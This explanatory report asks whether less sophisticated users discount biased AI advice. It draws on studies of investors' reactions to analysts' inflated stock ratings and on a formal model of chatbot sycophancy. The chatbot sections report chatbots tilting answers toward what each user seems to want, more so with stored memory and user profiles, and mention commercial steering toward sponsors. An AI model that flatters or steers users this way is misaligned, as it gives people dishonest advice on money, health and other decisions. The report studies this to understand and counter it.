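# Do less sophisticated users fail to correct for systematic bias in AI advice?

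## What it means to discount biased advice

Advice that is predictably biased in one direction need not mislead anyone. Suppose an adviser who appraises second-hand bicycles adds $10 to every honest estimate. A buyer who knows this can subtract $10 to recover the honest estimate, but a buyer who doesn't will overpay by $10 each time.

Economists have looked for these two kinds of buyer in the stock market. Stock analysts recommend buying too often, and *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) reports that large investors allow for this bias while small investors do not. The same question now arises for AI chatbots. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026), and people consult chatbots about money, health, work and the law. If the answers are biased, some users may fail to correct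 for the bias, and those users may be the ones who know least.

Advice has a *tilt* when it systematically errs in one direction. An adviser whose valuations are $10 too high as often as they are $10 too low has random error but no tilt, and a buyer who subtracted $10 from each valuation would end up $10 too low on average. Averaging several people's advice reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce a tilt they all share. If five advisers each add $10, their average is also $10 too high.

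The definition doesn't require the adviser to have a motive for the bias. In a separate paper on analysts, Malmendier and Shanthikumar divide the explanations for upward-biased recommendations into strategic ones, where analysts want to please company managers or win business for their firm, and nonstrategic ones, where analysts are too optimistic. The buyer of a stock or a bicycle has to subtract the same amount whether the bias is strategic or not.

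*Discounting* advice means correcting for the bias one expects in it before acting on it. A *naive user* expects less bias than the advice has. Conlon and Schwardmann define naivety this way in their model of chatbot advice, and the definition allows degrees. If the bicycle adviser adds $10, a buyer who expects $4 is naive, but less so than one who expects nothing. A buyer who expects $15 overcorrects and arrives at an estimate $5 too low. Naivety concerns what a person expects, so a buyer who expects the full $10 but fails to act on it can overpay without being naive.

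The bicycle case resembles an economic model in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), in which an informed sender wants listeners to believe that a value is higher than it is. In the equilibrium the paper describes, the sender inflates every message. Sophisticated listeners know by how much and can recover the truth, while credulous listeners take the message literally and act on a false belief. This result depends on a scale with no upper limit. If the adviser's form stops at $85, then bicycles worth $75, $80 and $90 are all listed at $85, and the listener can't tell them apart. Ratings that end at "strong buy" or five stars have the same problem, so even a listener who fully understands the bias loses information near the top of the scale.

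### Discounting is not distrust

Being sceptical of advice is different from discounting it for bias. *Reliance* is how far a person's decision moves towards the advice, whether or not the advice is biased. Someone who ignores half of all advice has low reliance but has not corrected for the direction of the bias. In the table, three buyers consider bicycles truly worth $40, $60 and $80. The sceptic starts from a guess of $60 for any bicycle and moves halfway to the adviser's figure.

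| True value | Adviser's figure | Literal buyer | Sceptic, moving halfway | Buyer who subtracts $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $50 | $50 | $55 | $40 |
| $60 | $70 | $70 | $65 | $60 |
| $80 | $90 | $90 | $75 | $80 |
| Average error | +$10 | +$10 | +$5 | $0 |

The sceptic still overpays on average, by half as much as the literal buyer, and also loses half of the adviser's information about which bicycles are good. As a result, the sceptic overvalues the cheap bicycle and undervalues the expensive one.

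A post on the blog Overcoming Bias gave small investors a translation table for stock ratings that works like the last column. If the analyst's firm has no stake in the stock, "strong buy" means buy, "buy" means hold and "hold" means sell. If the firm has a stake, each rating drops one more step. This is discounting, because it lowers the ratings but keeps the stocks in the same order. The post then said it would be better to put the money in an index fund whatever the analyst says. An investor who does that places no reliance on the ratings, so their bias has no effect on the decision.

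High reliance is no sign of naivety. A person who knows nothing about bicycles has a poor guess of their own and does well to follow a good adviser closely. If the advice has no tilt, or if the novice has already taken off the $10, following it all the way is the right policy. An experiment that finds inexperienced people moving further towards advice has therefore measured their reliance. To learn whether they are naive, the experimenter has to tilt the advice by a known amount, or compare advice that leans with advice that does not, and see whether people allow for the difference. (How big the allowance should be when users know the tilt only roughly is a separate calculation.)

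### The tilts of AI advice

This report considers three kinds of bias in AI advice. *Sycophancy* is a bias towards agreeing with, validating or flattering the user. *Optimism* is a bias towards rosy forecasts and assessments, such as of a business plan's prospects, regardless of who asks. *Commercial steering* is a bias towards the products of a sponsor or of the company that runs the system.

Optimism in this sense is a *constant tilt*, the same for every recipient, like the bicycle adviser's $10. Sycophancy is a *user-dependent tilt*, whose direction or size depends on who asks and what they seem to want. Commercial steering is a constant tilt if the system recommends one sponsor's mattress to everybody, and a user-dependent tilt if it picks the pitch to suit each customer.

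The distinction changes what a user has to know. Suppose a bicycle is worth $60 and an adviser tells people what they hope to hear. A seller who hopes for a high price hears $70, and a buyer who hopes for a low one hears $50. These errors average to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong. To correct the figures, the seller must subtract $10 and the buyer must add $10, so each has to work out what the adviser thought they wanted.

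User-dependent tilts also affect behaviour differently from constant ones. If everyone takes a constant tilt literally, everyone's decisions shift the same way. A flattering adviser can instead push apart people who favoured opposite choices before they asked. Conlon and Schwardmann call this *divergence*, and they call it *convergence* when advice brings such people closer together. Their term for the choice a person favours before taking advice is *leaning*.

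### What a user has to do

To correct for bias in advice, a user has to notice it, judge its direction and size, and adjust the decision to match. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain gives similar conditions for when an adviser discloses a conflict. Recipients must estimate whether, and how much, the conflict has influenced the advice, and then be able to correct for that influence. Cain gives reasons to expect difficulty at each of these steps.

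People who rightly believe that advisers can be biased may still fail to notice bias in their own adviser. Cain cites research finding that many patients readily accept that gifts and other conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected.

Judging the size of a bias requires knowing how tempting the adviser finds the incentive and how strongly professional norms hold the adviser back. Cain argues that most people picture biased advice as conscious corruption, whereas considerable research finds that the bias is more often unintentional. Someone who looks for dishonesty in a sincere adviser will find none and conclude that the advice needs little correction. Users probably make the same mistake with chatbots, since someone who sees no reason for a machine to lie may stop looking for bias. Not knowing the details about a particular adviser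 is a lesser obstacle. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that an investor who cannot tell which analysts have a conflict of interest can still correct for the average bias of all analysts. A chatbot user who cannot tell which answers are sponsored could similarly correct for the average bias of all the answers.

Knowing about an influence does not always remove its effect on a decision. In a 1994 article quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), the psychologists Wilson and Brekke surveyed attempts to warn people about biasing information. In some studies awareness removed the bias, while in others people corrected too little, too much, or not at all. As an example of overcorrection, people tend to rate a stranger as kinder when an experimenter has just put the idea of kindness into their heads, but once they realise where the idea came from, they often rate the stranger as less kind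 than they would have with no prompting.

Undercorrection is related to anchoring, in which any number a person has in mind pulls their estimate toward it. Cain describes a demonstration in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses followed the phone numbers, even though everyone could see the numbers were irrelevant. Similarly, a user who knows a chatbot's forecast is too optimistic may still start from it when making their own estimate.

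A user who fails at any of these steps acts on biased advice as though it were unbiased, so behavior alone doesn't show which step failed. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a warning can help someone who had not noticed the bias but can do little for someone who noticed it, judged its size correctly and still could not ignore the number.

### Three kinds of sophistication

"Less sophisticated" can mean at least three things, and a user may fit one description but not the others. The user may have less *knowledge of the subject*, such as medicine or bicycles. They may have less *knowledge of the adviser*, meaning how it tends to lean and for whom. Or they may have less *general reasoning skill and education*.

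Research on advertising makes a similar distinction. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, in *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, list the model's three kinds of knowledge as topic, persuasion and agent knowledge. Topic knowledge corresponds to knowledge of the subject. Knowledge of how persuasion works and of who is doing it covers most of what knowledge of the adviser means here. The list does not include general reasoning skill as a separate category.

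A doctor who has never used a chatbot may not know that it tends to agree with whatever a question implies. If she asks it about a drug dose, she can still check the answer against what she knows and reject it if it is wrong, so she reaches a sound decision without discounting anything. A heavy chatbot user with no medical training cannot check the dose, but he has seen the system approve of a hundred of his ideas, good and bad, and can treat its approval of the dose as weak evidence. A well-educated person with neither background could easily correct for the bias if told how large it is, but users usually aren't given that information.

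So we can't assume that a finding about one kind of sophistication holds for another, and it matters which kind a study measured. Malmendier and Shanthikumar sorted investors by the size of their trades. Large traders differ from small ones in nearly every relevant way: they employ full-time professionals who specialise in particular industries, make similar decisions repeatedly, and get frequent feedback. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who use AI tools at least weekly with people who use them less often. That is a rough measure of how well people know the adviser, and it would class the heavy user as more sophisticated than the doctor.

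### Three possible answers

The finance pattern may carry over to AI advice, in which case sophisticated users of a system that adds $10 would subtract about $10 and the rest would subtract nothing. Malmendier and Shanthikumar expected their result to extend to other markets where people take advice from someone with different interests, such as advertising and sales. It is much less clear that the result extends to chatbots, because analysts publish their ratings, so anyone can count how few are "sell", whereas a chatbot user ordinarily sees only the answers to their own questions.

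Or users may correct for the bias on average, but inexperienced users correct less. Regular users might take off roughly the full $10, and occasional users perhaps $5. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this reading of their experiment with about 1,500 American adults. The chatbot mostly gave arguments for whatever a participant already leaned towards, yet people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking to it than people who had no conversation. The narrowing was smaller among less frequent AI users. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have learned to expect agreement and allow for it. But views can also converge without any discounting. Suppose a seller first guesses that the $60 bicycle is worth $80 and a buyer guesses $40, and the flattering adviser tells them $70 and $50. If both believe the adviser completely, the gap between them falls from $40 to $20, but each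 is still $10 out.

It is also possible that few users correct enough, whatever their sophistication. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount advice from biased advisers less than they should, even when the conflict of interest is disclosed, and Cain's dissertation notes that anchoring affects novices and experts alike. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) reports an experiment in which receivers rated messages from senders who sometimes had an incentive to mislead them. The incentive led senders to choose more false messages. Receivers knew about the incentive in every round and had practised as senders themselves, but their ratings did not change with it. They did take account of the sender's political party, so they were not simply inattentive. The senders were people, so it remains open whether users treat a chatbot the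 same way.

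## How investors react to biased analyst recommendations

Brokerage firms employ analysts to study companies and rate their shares, usually on a five-step scale: strong buy, buy, hold, sell and strong sell. The ratings are biased in a known direction and published on a known date, and the stock exchange records the trades that follow. Researchers can therefore compare how large and small investors respond to the same ratings and test whether each group adjusts for the bias.

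### Why the ratings tilt upwards

Malmendier and Shanthikumar describe several pressures on analysts, nearly all of which push ratings up. The most obvious is that a "buy" tends to bring the brokerage more trades, and so more commission. Anyone with money can act on a "buy", but a "sell" mostly interests people who already own the stock, because few investors can easily sell short (sell borrowed shares and buy them back later, hoping for a lower price). Company managers call analysts to complain about low ratings, and some stop giving information to analysts who won't rate them well. Fund managers who hold a stock also press analysts to keep its rating high.

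Underwriting also puts pressure on analysts to give favourable ratings. When a company issues new shares or bonds, an investment bank sells them to investors for a fee, and many banks also own a brokerage that employs analysts. An *affiliated analyst* works for a firm that underwrites securities of the company the analyst rates. Banks and companies generally treat favourable ratings as part of the underwriting deal.

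Some of the optimism in ratings arises without any pressure on analysts. Analysts have some choice about which companies to cover, and they tend to choose ones whose prospects they like. They like a few of those companies only because they have overestimated them, so even an honest analyst's ratings can be too high on average. Concern for reputation counteracts this optimism. Bernhardt, Wan and Xiao point out that brokerages want analysts whose ratings make money for investors, because profitable advice also generates trading.

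The resulting ratings leaned heavily toward buy. In a 2004 working paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar tabulated 121,130 ratings issued between October 1993 and December 2002. About 59% were buy or strong buy, 37% were hold, and 4.6% were sell or strong sell. Affiliated analysts gave a buy or strong buy 72% of the time and a negative rating 2.3% of the time. Analysts at firms that never underwrote anything were the least generous, giving negative ratings about 8% of the time.

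Affiliated analysts still gave higher ratings than unaffiliated analysts even when Malmendier and Shanthikumar looked only at companies that had recently issued shares or bonds. On a scale where 3 is hold and 4 is buy, affiliated analysts averaged 4.01 for these companies and unaffiliated analysts 3.79. This comparison matters because lopsided ratings alone don't establish bias, since analysts might mostly cover good companies.

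The returns are also evidence that the ratings are biased. Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated the returns of an investor who took every rating literally, buying after a buy or strong buy and selling short after a sell or strong sell. Over the following year, this investor would have fallen 17.8% short of the expected return when following affiliated analysts and 4.5% short when following unaffiliated ones. For an investor who bought only the strong buys and sold everything else, the shortfalls would have been 3.9% and 2.5%.

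Those figures probably overstate the damage. The expected return was extrapolated from each stock's performance over an earlier year, so a stock that had risen sharply had to keep rising sharply to meet it. A simpler comparison gives smaller gaps. Among companies that had recently issued shares, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over a year, following unaffiliated analysts returned 13.8%, and buying every such stock at issue returned 15.8%. Both measures give the same ranking, with affiliated advice the worst.

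### What large and small traders did

*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) matched analysts' ratings to trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Large traders bought after a strong buy, did nothing unusual after a buy, and sold after a hold. Small traders followed the ratings literally, buying after both a strong buy and a buy and doing nothing unusual after a hold. Large traders discounted the ratings more when the analyst was affiliated with the stock's underwriter.

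The 2004 working paper reports the same pattern and describes the method in detail. The exchange's records did not identify the traders, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trade size as a proxy. They attributed trades under $20,000 to individuals and trades over $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds, and excluded trades in between. They took the cutoffs from research on three months of trading in 1990–91 for which the traders' identities were available.

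Every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so the researchers needed a way to tell which of them was reacting to news. They looked for the one in a hurry. At any moment a stock has an ask price, at which an investor can buy immediately, and a slightly lower bid price, at which an investor can sell immediately. A trade near the ask counted as started by the buyer, and a trade near the bid as started by the seller. For each stock, day and group of traders, the imbalance was then

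(buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells).

If small traders start 30 purchases and 20 sales, the imbalance is 10/50, or 0.2. Some stocks always attract more buying than others, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar subtracted the stock's average imbalance for the year and divided by the imbalance's standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. With an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3, an imbalance of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.5, and an imbalance equal to the average becomes a score of zero.

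The table gives their estimates for February 1994 to July 2001, combining the day of the rating and the next trading day. Each figure for affiliated analysts is the unaffiliated estimate plus the estimated effect of affiliation.

| Rating | Large traders, unaffiliated analyst | Small traders, unaffiliated analyst | Large traders, affiliated analyst | Small traders, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
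| Strong buy | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| Buy | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Sell | −0.12 | −0.14 | too few ratings | too few ratings |
| Strong sell | −0.10 | −0.11 | too few ratings | too few ratings |

These effects are small, with ratings accounting for less than 1% of the variation in either group's trading.

Small traders reacted about twice as strongly as large ones to a strong buy recommendation, and more than ten times as strongly to a buy. This difference alone would show only that small traders rely more on analysts, since large traders have other sources of information. Large traders' reaction to holds is better evidence that they correct for bias, because they sold, as if they had moved every rating down a step. A reader who trusts analysts only a little, but takes the scale at face value, would have no reason to sell after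 a hold.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also separated upgrades from downgrades, and the results complicate this reading. Large traders' selling after hold ratings came mostly from downgrades, where the score was −0.15. After upgrades to hold, the score was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Large traders also bought after upgrades to buy (+0.09) and sold after downgrades to buy (−0.08). A downgrade from strong buy to buy is bad news whether or not ratings are biased, so an investor who follows changes will sell after it without thinking about bias. At least part of what looks like subtracting bias in the table is therefore a response to rating changes. Small traders paid much less attention to changes, and bought after a buy rating whether it was an upgrade or a downgrade.

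The comparison between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts is cleaner evidence of discounting. Large traders' buying after a strong buy recommendation disappeared when the analyst was affiliated, while small traders' buying hardly changed. But small traders' failure to discount is also easiest to excuse here, because they may not have known which analysts were affiliated.

### Could small investors have known better?

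Information about who underwrote each stock was public, but finding it took some effort, and households, unlike pension funds, have no staff to look it up. The 2007 article lists information costs and naivety as possible explanations for the small traders' behaviour.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that ignorance of affiliation is not the whole explanation. One of their two arguments is that investors who can't tell which analysts are affiliated can still correct for the average bias, and small traders' failure to sell after hold recommendations suggests that they did not. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out that small traders were unaware of the average bias.

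They also point to analysts whose independence was easy to see. Of the 382 brokerages in the data, 105 had not underwritten any share issues since 1987, and independent firms often advertised their independence. Stocks these firms rated buy or strong buy fell only 0.2% short of their expected return over a year, compared with 18.2% for those recommended by affiliated analysts. A small investor who worried about conflicts of interest but had no time to research them could have followed only these firms. But small traders responded less to these firms' buy and strong buy ratings than to other analysts'.

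This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the difference in response was only marginally significant and the 105 firms issued about 5% of the ratings, so many small investors may never have heard of them. Malmendier and Shanthikumar checked for this problem by restricting the comparison to larger brokerages. The result held for strong buys, but they had size data for only a small part of the sample.

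Inattention could also explain why small traders don't correct for the bias. Malmendier and Shanthikumar doubt this, because small traders reacted strongly to the ratings and so should also have noticed how few were "sell". But someone who looks up one stock and sees "buy" learns nothing about the other 121,129 ratings. An investor could follow analysts closely for years, one stock at a time, without seeing how rare "sell" ratings are overall.

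There is evidence against several simpler explanations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found much the same pattern when they looked only at the analysts on *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual list of the best, which suggests that small investors weren't just following worse analysts. Large investors' trading peaked on the day the rating came out, so they probably hadn't already traded on the news. Their average trade was only slightly smaller when an affiliated analyst recommended a stock, at about $210,000 instead of $217,000, so the pattern probably didn't come from counting large investors as small ones.

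Large investors may also have known something the public did not, which is harder to rule out. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, studied cases in which an analyst publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to that analyst sold it. They propose that the analyst gives good and mediocre companies the same favourable rating and privately tells the fund manager which is which. Two findings support this explanation. Fund managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in star-analyst competitions, apparently to return the favour. Among positively rated stocks, those that the voting managers bought did better than those they sold.

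If analysts also shared their real views privately with large traders in the 1990s, some of what looks like those traders discounting biased ratings was due to better information. A fund manager who hears an analyst's real opinion by phone doesn't need to estimate the bias in the published rating. Experienced chatbot users have no such private source, so they would not share this part of the institutions' advantage.

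### Reacting to the report or to what it says

Some evidence suggests that small traders react more to the release of a report than to its content. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007) found that small traders were on average net buyers after an analyst revised a recommendation, regardless of what the recommendation was. Large traders tended to be net sellers after downgrades and sell ratings. Large traders made money on these trades, while small traders lost money. The study covered more than 50,000 reports by 2,794 analysts between 1993 and 1999, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006).

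This seems to contradict the table above, in which small traders sold after sell ratings. The difference may come partly from how trading was measured. Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured it relative to what was normal for each stock, and small traders in their sample normally started more purchases than sales. A sell rating could therefore make small traders buy less than usual but still buy more than they sold.

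A result in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2004 working paper also fits the findings of Mikhail and colleagues. Among small trades, those of $5,000 or less showed significant extra buying after a hold recommendation (+0.07), while those between $5,000 and $20,000 showed almost none. Investors who took a hold literally would not buy, so the people making the smallest trades were apparently buying because the stock had come to their attention.

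This difference matters for anyone trying to help these investors. In the bicycle example, telling buyers about the $10 will help those who take the appraiser's estimates literally to pay a fairer price, but it won't help those who buy whenever the appraiser mentions a bicycle, because they aren't responding to the estimate.

### Different messages for different readers

If small investors take ratings literally and large investors do not, an analyst can exploit the difference. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, looked for signs of this in the earnings-per-share forecasts that analysts also publish.

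An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both the rating and the earnings forecast. An analyst responding to incentives has reason to treat the two differently. A high rating pleases the company's managers and attracts small investors, but a high forecast does neither. Managers like to announce earnings that beat the forecast, and often press analysts to lower it shortly beforehand. A high rating with a low forecast therefore suggests that the analyst is acting strategically, while a high rating with a high forecast is compatible with sincere optimism.

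The researchers compared each forecast's optimism, relative to other analysts' forecasts, with the optimism of the same analyst's latest rating of the stock. The more optimistic an affiliated analyst's rating was, the less optimistic the forecast tended to be, while unaffiliated analysts showed no significant relationship between the two. Affiliated analysts also kept a strong buy rating in place 81 days longer than unaffiliated analysts before lowering it, though both groups updated their forecasts at almost the same speed.

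The researchers then scored each analyst by the gap between their ratings and forecasts. Depending on how the score was calculated, between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts also showed signs of strategic distortion. The range is too wide for the exact share to mean much, but it suggests that underwriting is not the only motive. Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite a 2006 study by Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, which concluded that the upward bias is driven by the wish to generate trades rather than by underwriting. Individual analysts' tendency to distort persisted over time, so a reader could learn something about an analyst's honesty by comparing their past ratings and forecasts. The final version of the paper, *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014), reports that strategic distortion was common and increased with measures of the analyst's conflict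 of interest.

*The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who used the strategy made less accurate forecasts about the companies concerned, but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion.

Small investors' behaviour helps explain why analysts could keep their forecasts low. In the 2009 paper, large investors bought after an analyst raised a forecast and sold after a cut, while small investors bought after either. A cautious forecast therefore did not stop small investors from buying, and large investors could tell that the rating was generous anyway.

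This makes the bias harder to classify than the bicycle appraiser's $10. Everyone sees the same "buy", so the rating itself has a constant bias. But the analyst chooses both the rating and what accompanies it, knowing that different readers will use different parts. In the 2009 paper, the people who depended most on the rating were getting the least reliable part.

### How far to trust trade size

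The evidence so far uses small trades as an imperfect proxy for trades by small investors. A pension fund can split a big order into many small ones, and a rich individual can buy $60,000 of stock in a single trade. Malmendier and Shanthikumar checked the proxy against quarterly records of institutional ownership in each company. As expected, institutional ownership rose when large trades leaned towards buying and fell when small trades did, but the correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.12 in absolute value.

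Random misclassification would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so it is unlikely to have created the difference between them. Order-splitting would be a bigger problem if institutions did it more for some ratings than for others. A 2002 study by Iskoz, cited by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, avoids these problems by using quarterly ownership records. It found signs that institutions allowed for the bias of affiliated analysts, but those records can't show how investors traded in the two days after a rating.

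In the 2009 paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar say that the trade-size proxy worked only until about 2000, when the distinction between small and large trades began to disappear.

One of the more hopeful results in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's working paper is that small traders began to discount analysts' ratings after the scandals of 2001 and 2002. In one of these, Merrill Lynch's Henry Blodget was revealed to have privately called stocks "crap" that he had praised in public. From May 2002, when regulators were also bringing in new rules on disclosing conflicts, small traders reacted less to ratings overall and began to sell after holds. They also started to buy on the recommendations of analysts at independent firms. Malmendier and Shanthikumar suggest that small investors learned from stark evidence of dishonesty, after merely having information available had not been enough. They may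 be right, but if institutions were by then making more small trades, some of the "small investors" who had learned to discount ratings may have been institutions such as pension funds.

### Later evidence on retail investors

Researchers have since found another way to identify trades by individual (retail) investors. American brokers usually send an individual's order to a trading firm that fills it at a price a fraction of a cent better than the market price. Trades at such fractional prices are therefore likely to be retail trades, and the fraction shows whether the customer was buying or selling. McLean, Pontiff and Reilly (2020) applied this method to trades from October 2006 to 2019 in *Retail Investors and Analysts*.

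The retail investors in this study seem much more discerning. They bought more after an analyst raised a recommendation and sold more after a cut, and their response was about twice as strong, or stronger still on one measure, when the analyst was on *Institutional Investor*'s list. Retail trades that followed an analyst's revision earned more than other retail trades. The effects were again small. A one-step upgrade moved the balance of retail buying and selling by about half a percentage point, on a measure whose standard deviation is 43 points.

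McLean and colleagues note that this conflicts with both 2007 studies, which found small traders' reactions uninformed. They point out that their data begin after the reforms of the early 2000s, which aimed to reduce analysts' bias and put individual investors on a more equal footing. They also leave open whether the small trades in the older studies really were retail trades.

The two sets of results can also both be true because McLean and colleagues studied changes in ratings, and a constant bias cancels out of a change. If the bicycle appraiser raises an estimate from $70 to $80, a buyer can learn that the appraiser really thinks the bicycle is worth $10 more, without knowing that both figures are $10 too high. So a retail investor who responds sensibly to upgrades and downgrades may or may not correct for bias in the ratings themselves. Like large traders in the 1990s, the later investors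 traded in the direction of the rating change. This test does not show whether they would also sell after a plain "hold" or trust an affiliated analyst less.

The old and new evidence on earnings forecasts is consistent. McLean and colleagues found that retail investors bought more after forecasts were either raised or cut, with a larger increase in buying after cuts. They suggest that forecasts confuse people because, unlike ratings, they don't include a recommended action. Retail investors did, however, trade in the direction of forecasts from the listed analysts.

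Account records are better still, because they show who made each trade. *Whose Money is Smart?* (2016) uses such records from China and reports that institutions bought after strong buy and buy ratings, sold after hold and sell ratings, and profited from these trades. Individuals traded in the opposite direction. The paper attributes this to individuals' ignorance of analysts' conflicts of interest, but that explanation fits poorly with their selling after buy ratings, since someone who took those ratings literally would have bought.

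A simpler explanation may be that individuals sold because institutions were buying, without having read the rating. If the two groups make up most of the market, individuals must sell whatever institutions buy on balance. Some individuals could have left standing offers to sell at a certain price, which institutions accepted once the rating came out. Luo, Ravina and colleagues (2024), in *Retail Investors’ Contrarian Behavior Around News, Attention, and the Momentum Effect*, found a similar tendency in American account records, where a large share of retail investors traded against big earnings surprises. They did not study ratings, but their result is a reason not to treat every retail trade as a judgment on the latest advice.

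Retail investors also differ in how they react to the same news. In *Heterogeneous Retail Investors and their Trading Behavior*, Glover separated a sophisticated group, the "Savvy", from an unsophisticated one, the "Naïve". In response to the same company announcements, the Savvy bought on good news and sold on bad, while the Naïve did the reverse. Opposite trades like these can cancel out in an average. Small investors' zero reaction to "hold" recommendations in the 1990s, which Malmendier and Shanthikumar interpreted as taking the word literally, could therefore have come from some of them selling while others bought.

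## How large a correct discount is

Large traders sold after a hold recommendation, which suggests that they discounted the ratings, but we can't tell from trading records whether they discounted them by the right amount. To judge that, we need to know what a person would decide if they handled the advice correctly. Conlon and Schwardmann work this out for chatbots in an appendix, using a simple model in which two people with opposite leanings consult the same sycophantic AI.

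### Subtract first, then weigh

Suppose the two owners of a café disagree about the price of a coffee. One thinks a $1 rise would be best and the other thinks a $1 cut would be, so their starting guesses, μ, are +1 and −1. Each privately asks a chatbot, which has its own estimate, s, of the best change. The estimate is imperfect but has no tilt. The chatbot then shifts it towards what the user favours and sends the message

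m = s + βd

Here d is +1 for the owner who leans towards a rise and −1 for the one who leans towards a cut, and β is the amount of sycophancy, in dollars. In the model, the chatbot chooses this message by balancing a penalty of (m − s)² for misreporting its estimate against a reward of 2βdm for leaning the user's way, and the best choice is a shift of exactly β. If s is 0 and β is 0.5, the first owner reads "raise it by 50 cents" and the second reads "cut it by 50 cents".

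The owners don't know β, but suppose they know its average across chatbots, β̄. The correct response has two steps. They subtract β̄d from the message, and then they average the result with their own guess:

decision = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d)

w = σu² ÷ (σu² + σa² + σβ²)

The weight w depends on three variances, which measure how unsure the user is of their own guess (σu²), how unreliable the chatbot's honest estimate is (σa²), and how much sycophancy varies around its average (σβ²). If these are 2, 1 and 1, w is 0.5.

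A user who knows the tilt only roughly should still subtract the whole average tilt, but should then rely on the advice somewhat less. If the owners knew β exactly, σβ² would be zero and w would rise from a half to two thirds. Users who are uncertain about the tilt therefore get less information from the chatbot, even when their discount is right on average.

With w at 0.5, owners who expect the right amount of sycophancy subtract it, recover the estimate of 0, and settle on +0.50 and −0.50. The gap between them shrinks from $2 to $1. Owners who expect no sycophancy take the messages literally and settle on +0.75 and −0.75, so their gap shrinks only to $1.50. In general, the advice changes the gap by

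w × [2(β − expected β) − initial gap]

The 2 is there because the chatbot pushes the two users in opposite directions. Choices diverge only when this expression is positive, that is, when the unexpected part of the tilt exceeds half the initial gap. For café owners who expect no sycophancy, the chatbot would have to tilt its advice by more than $1. If its honest estimate were 0, it would then be recommending a bigger rise than the first owner originally wanted.

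Like the seller and buyer of the bicycle, the naive owners converged without discounting anything. Two owners who discounted perfectly but gave the chatbot a weight of only 0.25 would have moved closer by the same 50 cents. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know the weight, w. They can estimate it by raising the sycophancy without telling users, as Conlon and Schwardmann did with a second chatbot, and measuring how much decisions change. Each dollar of sycophancy that users don't expect should widen the gap by 2w.

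The same steps work for a constant bias. Suppose the chatbot overestimates what customers will pay by 50 cents for everybody. Both owners should subtract 50 cents from its estimate. If they don't, both end up 25 cents too high, and the gap between them is the same as if they had corrected for the bias.

| | Owner who favoured a rise | Owner who favoured a cut | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
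| No advice | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | $2.00 | $0 |
| Either tilt, fully expected | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Sycophancy of $0.50, not expected | +$0.75 | −$0.75 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Constant tilt of $0.50, not expected | +$0.75 | −$0.25 | $1.00 | +$0.25 |

When users fail to correct for a constant bias in advice, their average decision shifts, so researchers could look for this failure in small investors' total buying. Failing to correct for sycophancy changes only the gap between decisions.

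### Why chatbots are harder to correct for than analysts

A user correcting for sycophancy needs to know d as well as the size of the tilt, whereas an investor correcting for analysts' optimism needs only the size. If a café owner words the question neutrally, the chatbot may have no opinion to agree with, and subtracting 50 cents would then be a mistake.

A chatbot can take clues from a user's history as well as from the wording of a question. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. The models tended to agree more when they had this context, and agreement rose most when they had a stored profile of the user, by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems, which retrieve snippets from earlier chats, may also increase sycophancy. Two people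 can therefore ask the same question and get differently biased answers, and a person's discount may become too small as the chatbot stores more about them.

Chatbots' answers are also private, unlike analysts' ratings, so neither café owner can look up what the chatbot told the other. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives an example with two questions about intermittent fasting. A user who hints that fasting works reads that the evidence is encouraging, while a user who calls it a fad reads that the case looks weak. Each answer seems sensible to someone who hasn't seen the other.

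In the model, a user can get round this by asking once as someone who favours a rise and once as someone who favours a cut, then averaging the answers. The answers of +0.50 and −0.50 average to zero, which is the honest estimate, and the user doesn't need to know β. This fails if the chatbot has stored which side the user is really on. It also doesn't remove a constant tilt, which raises both answers equally.

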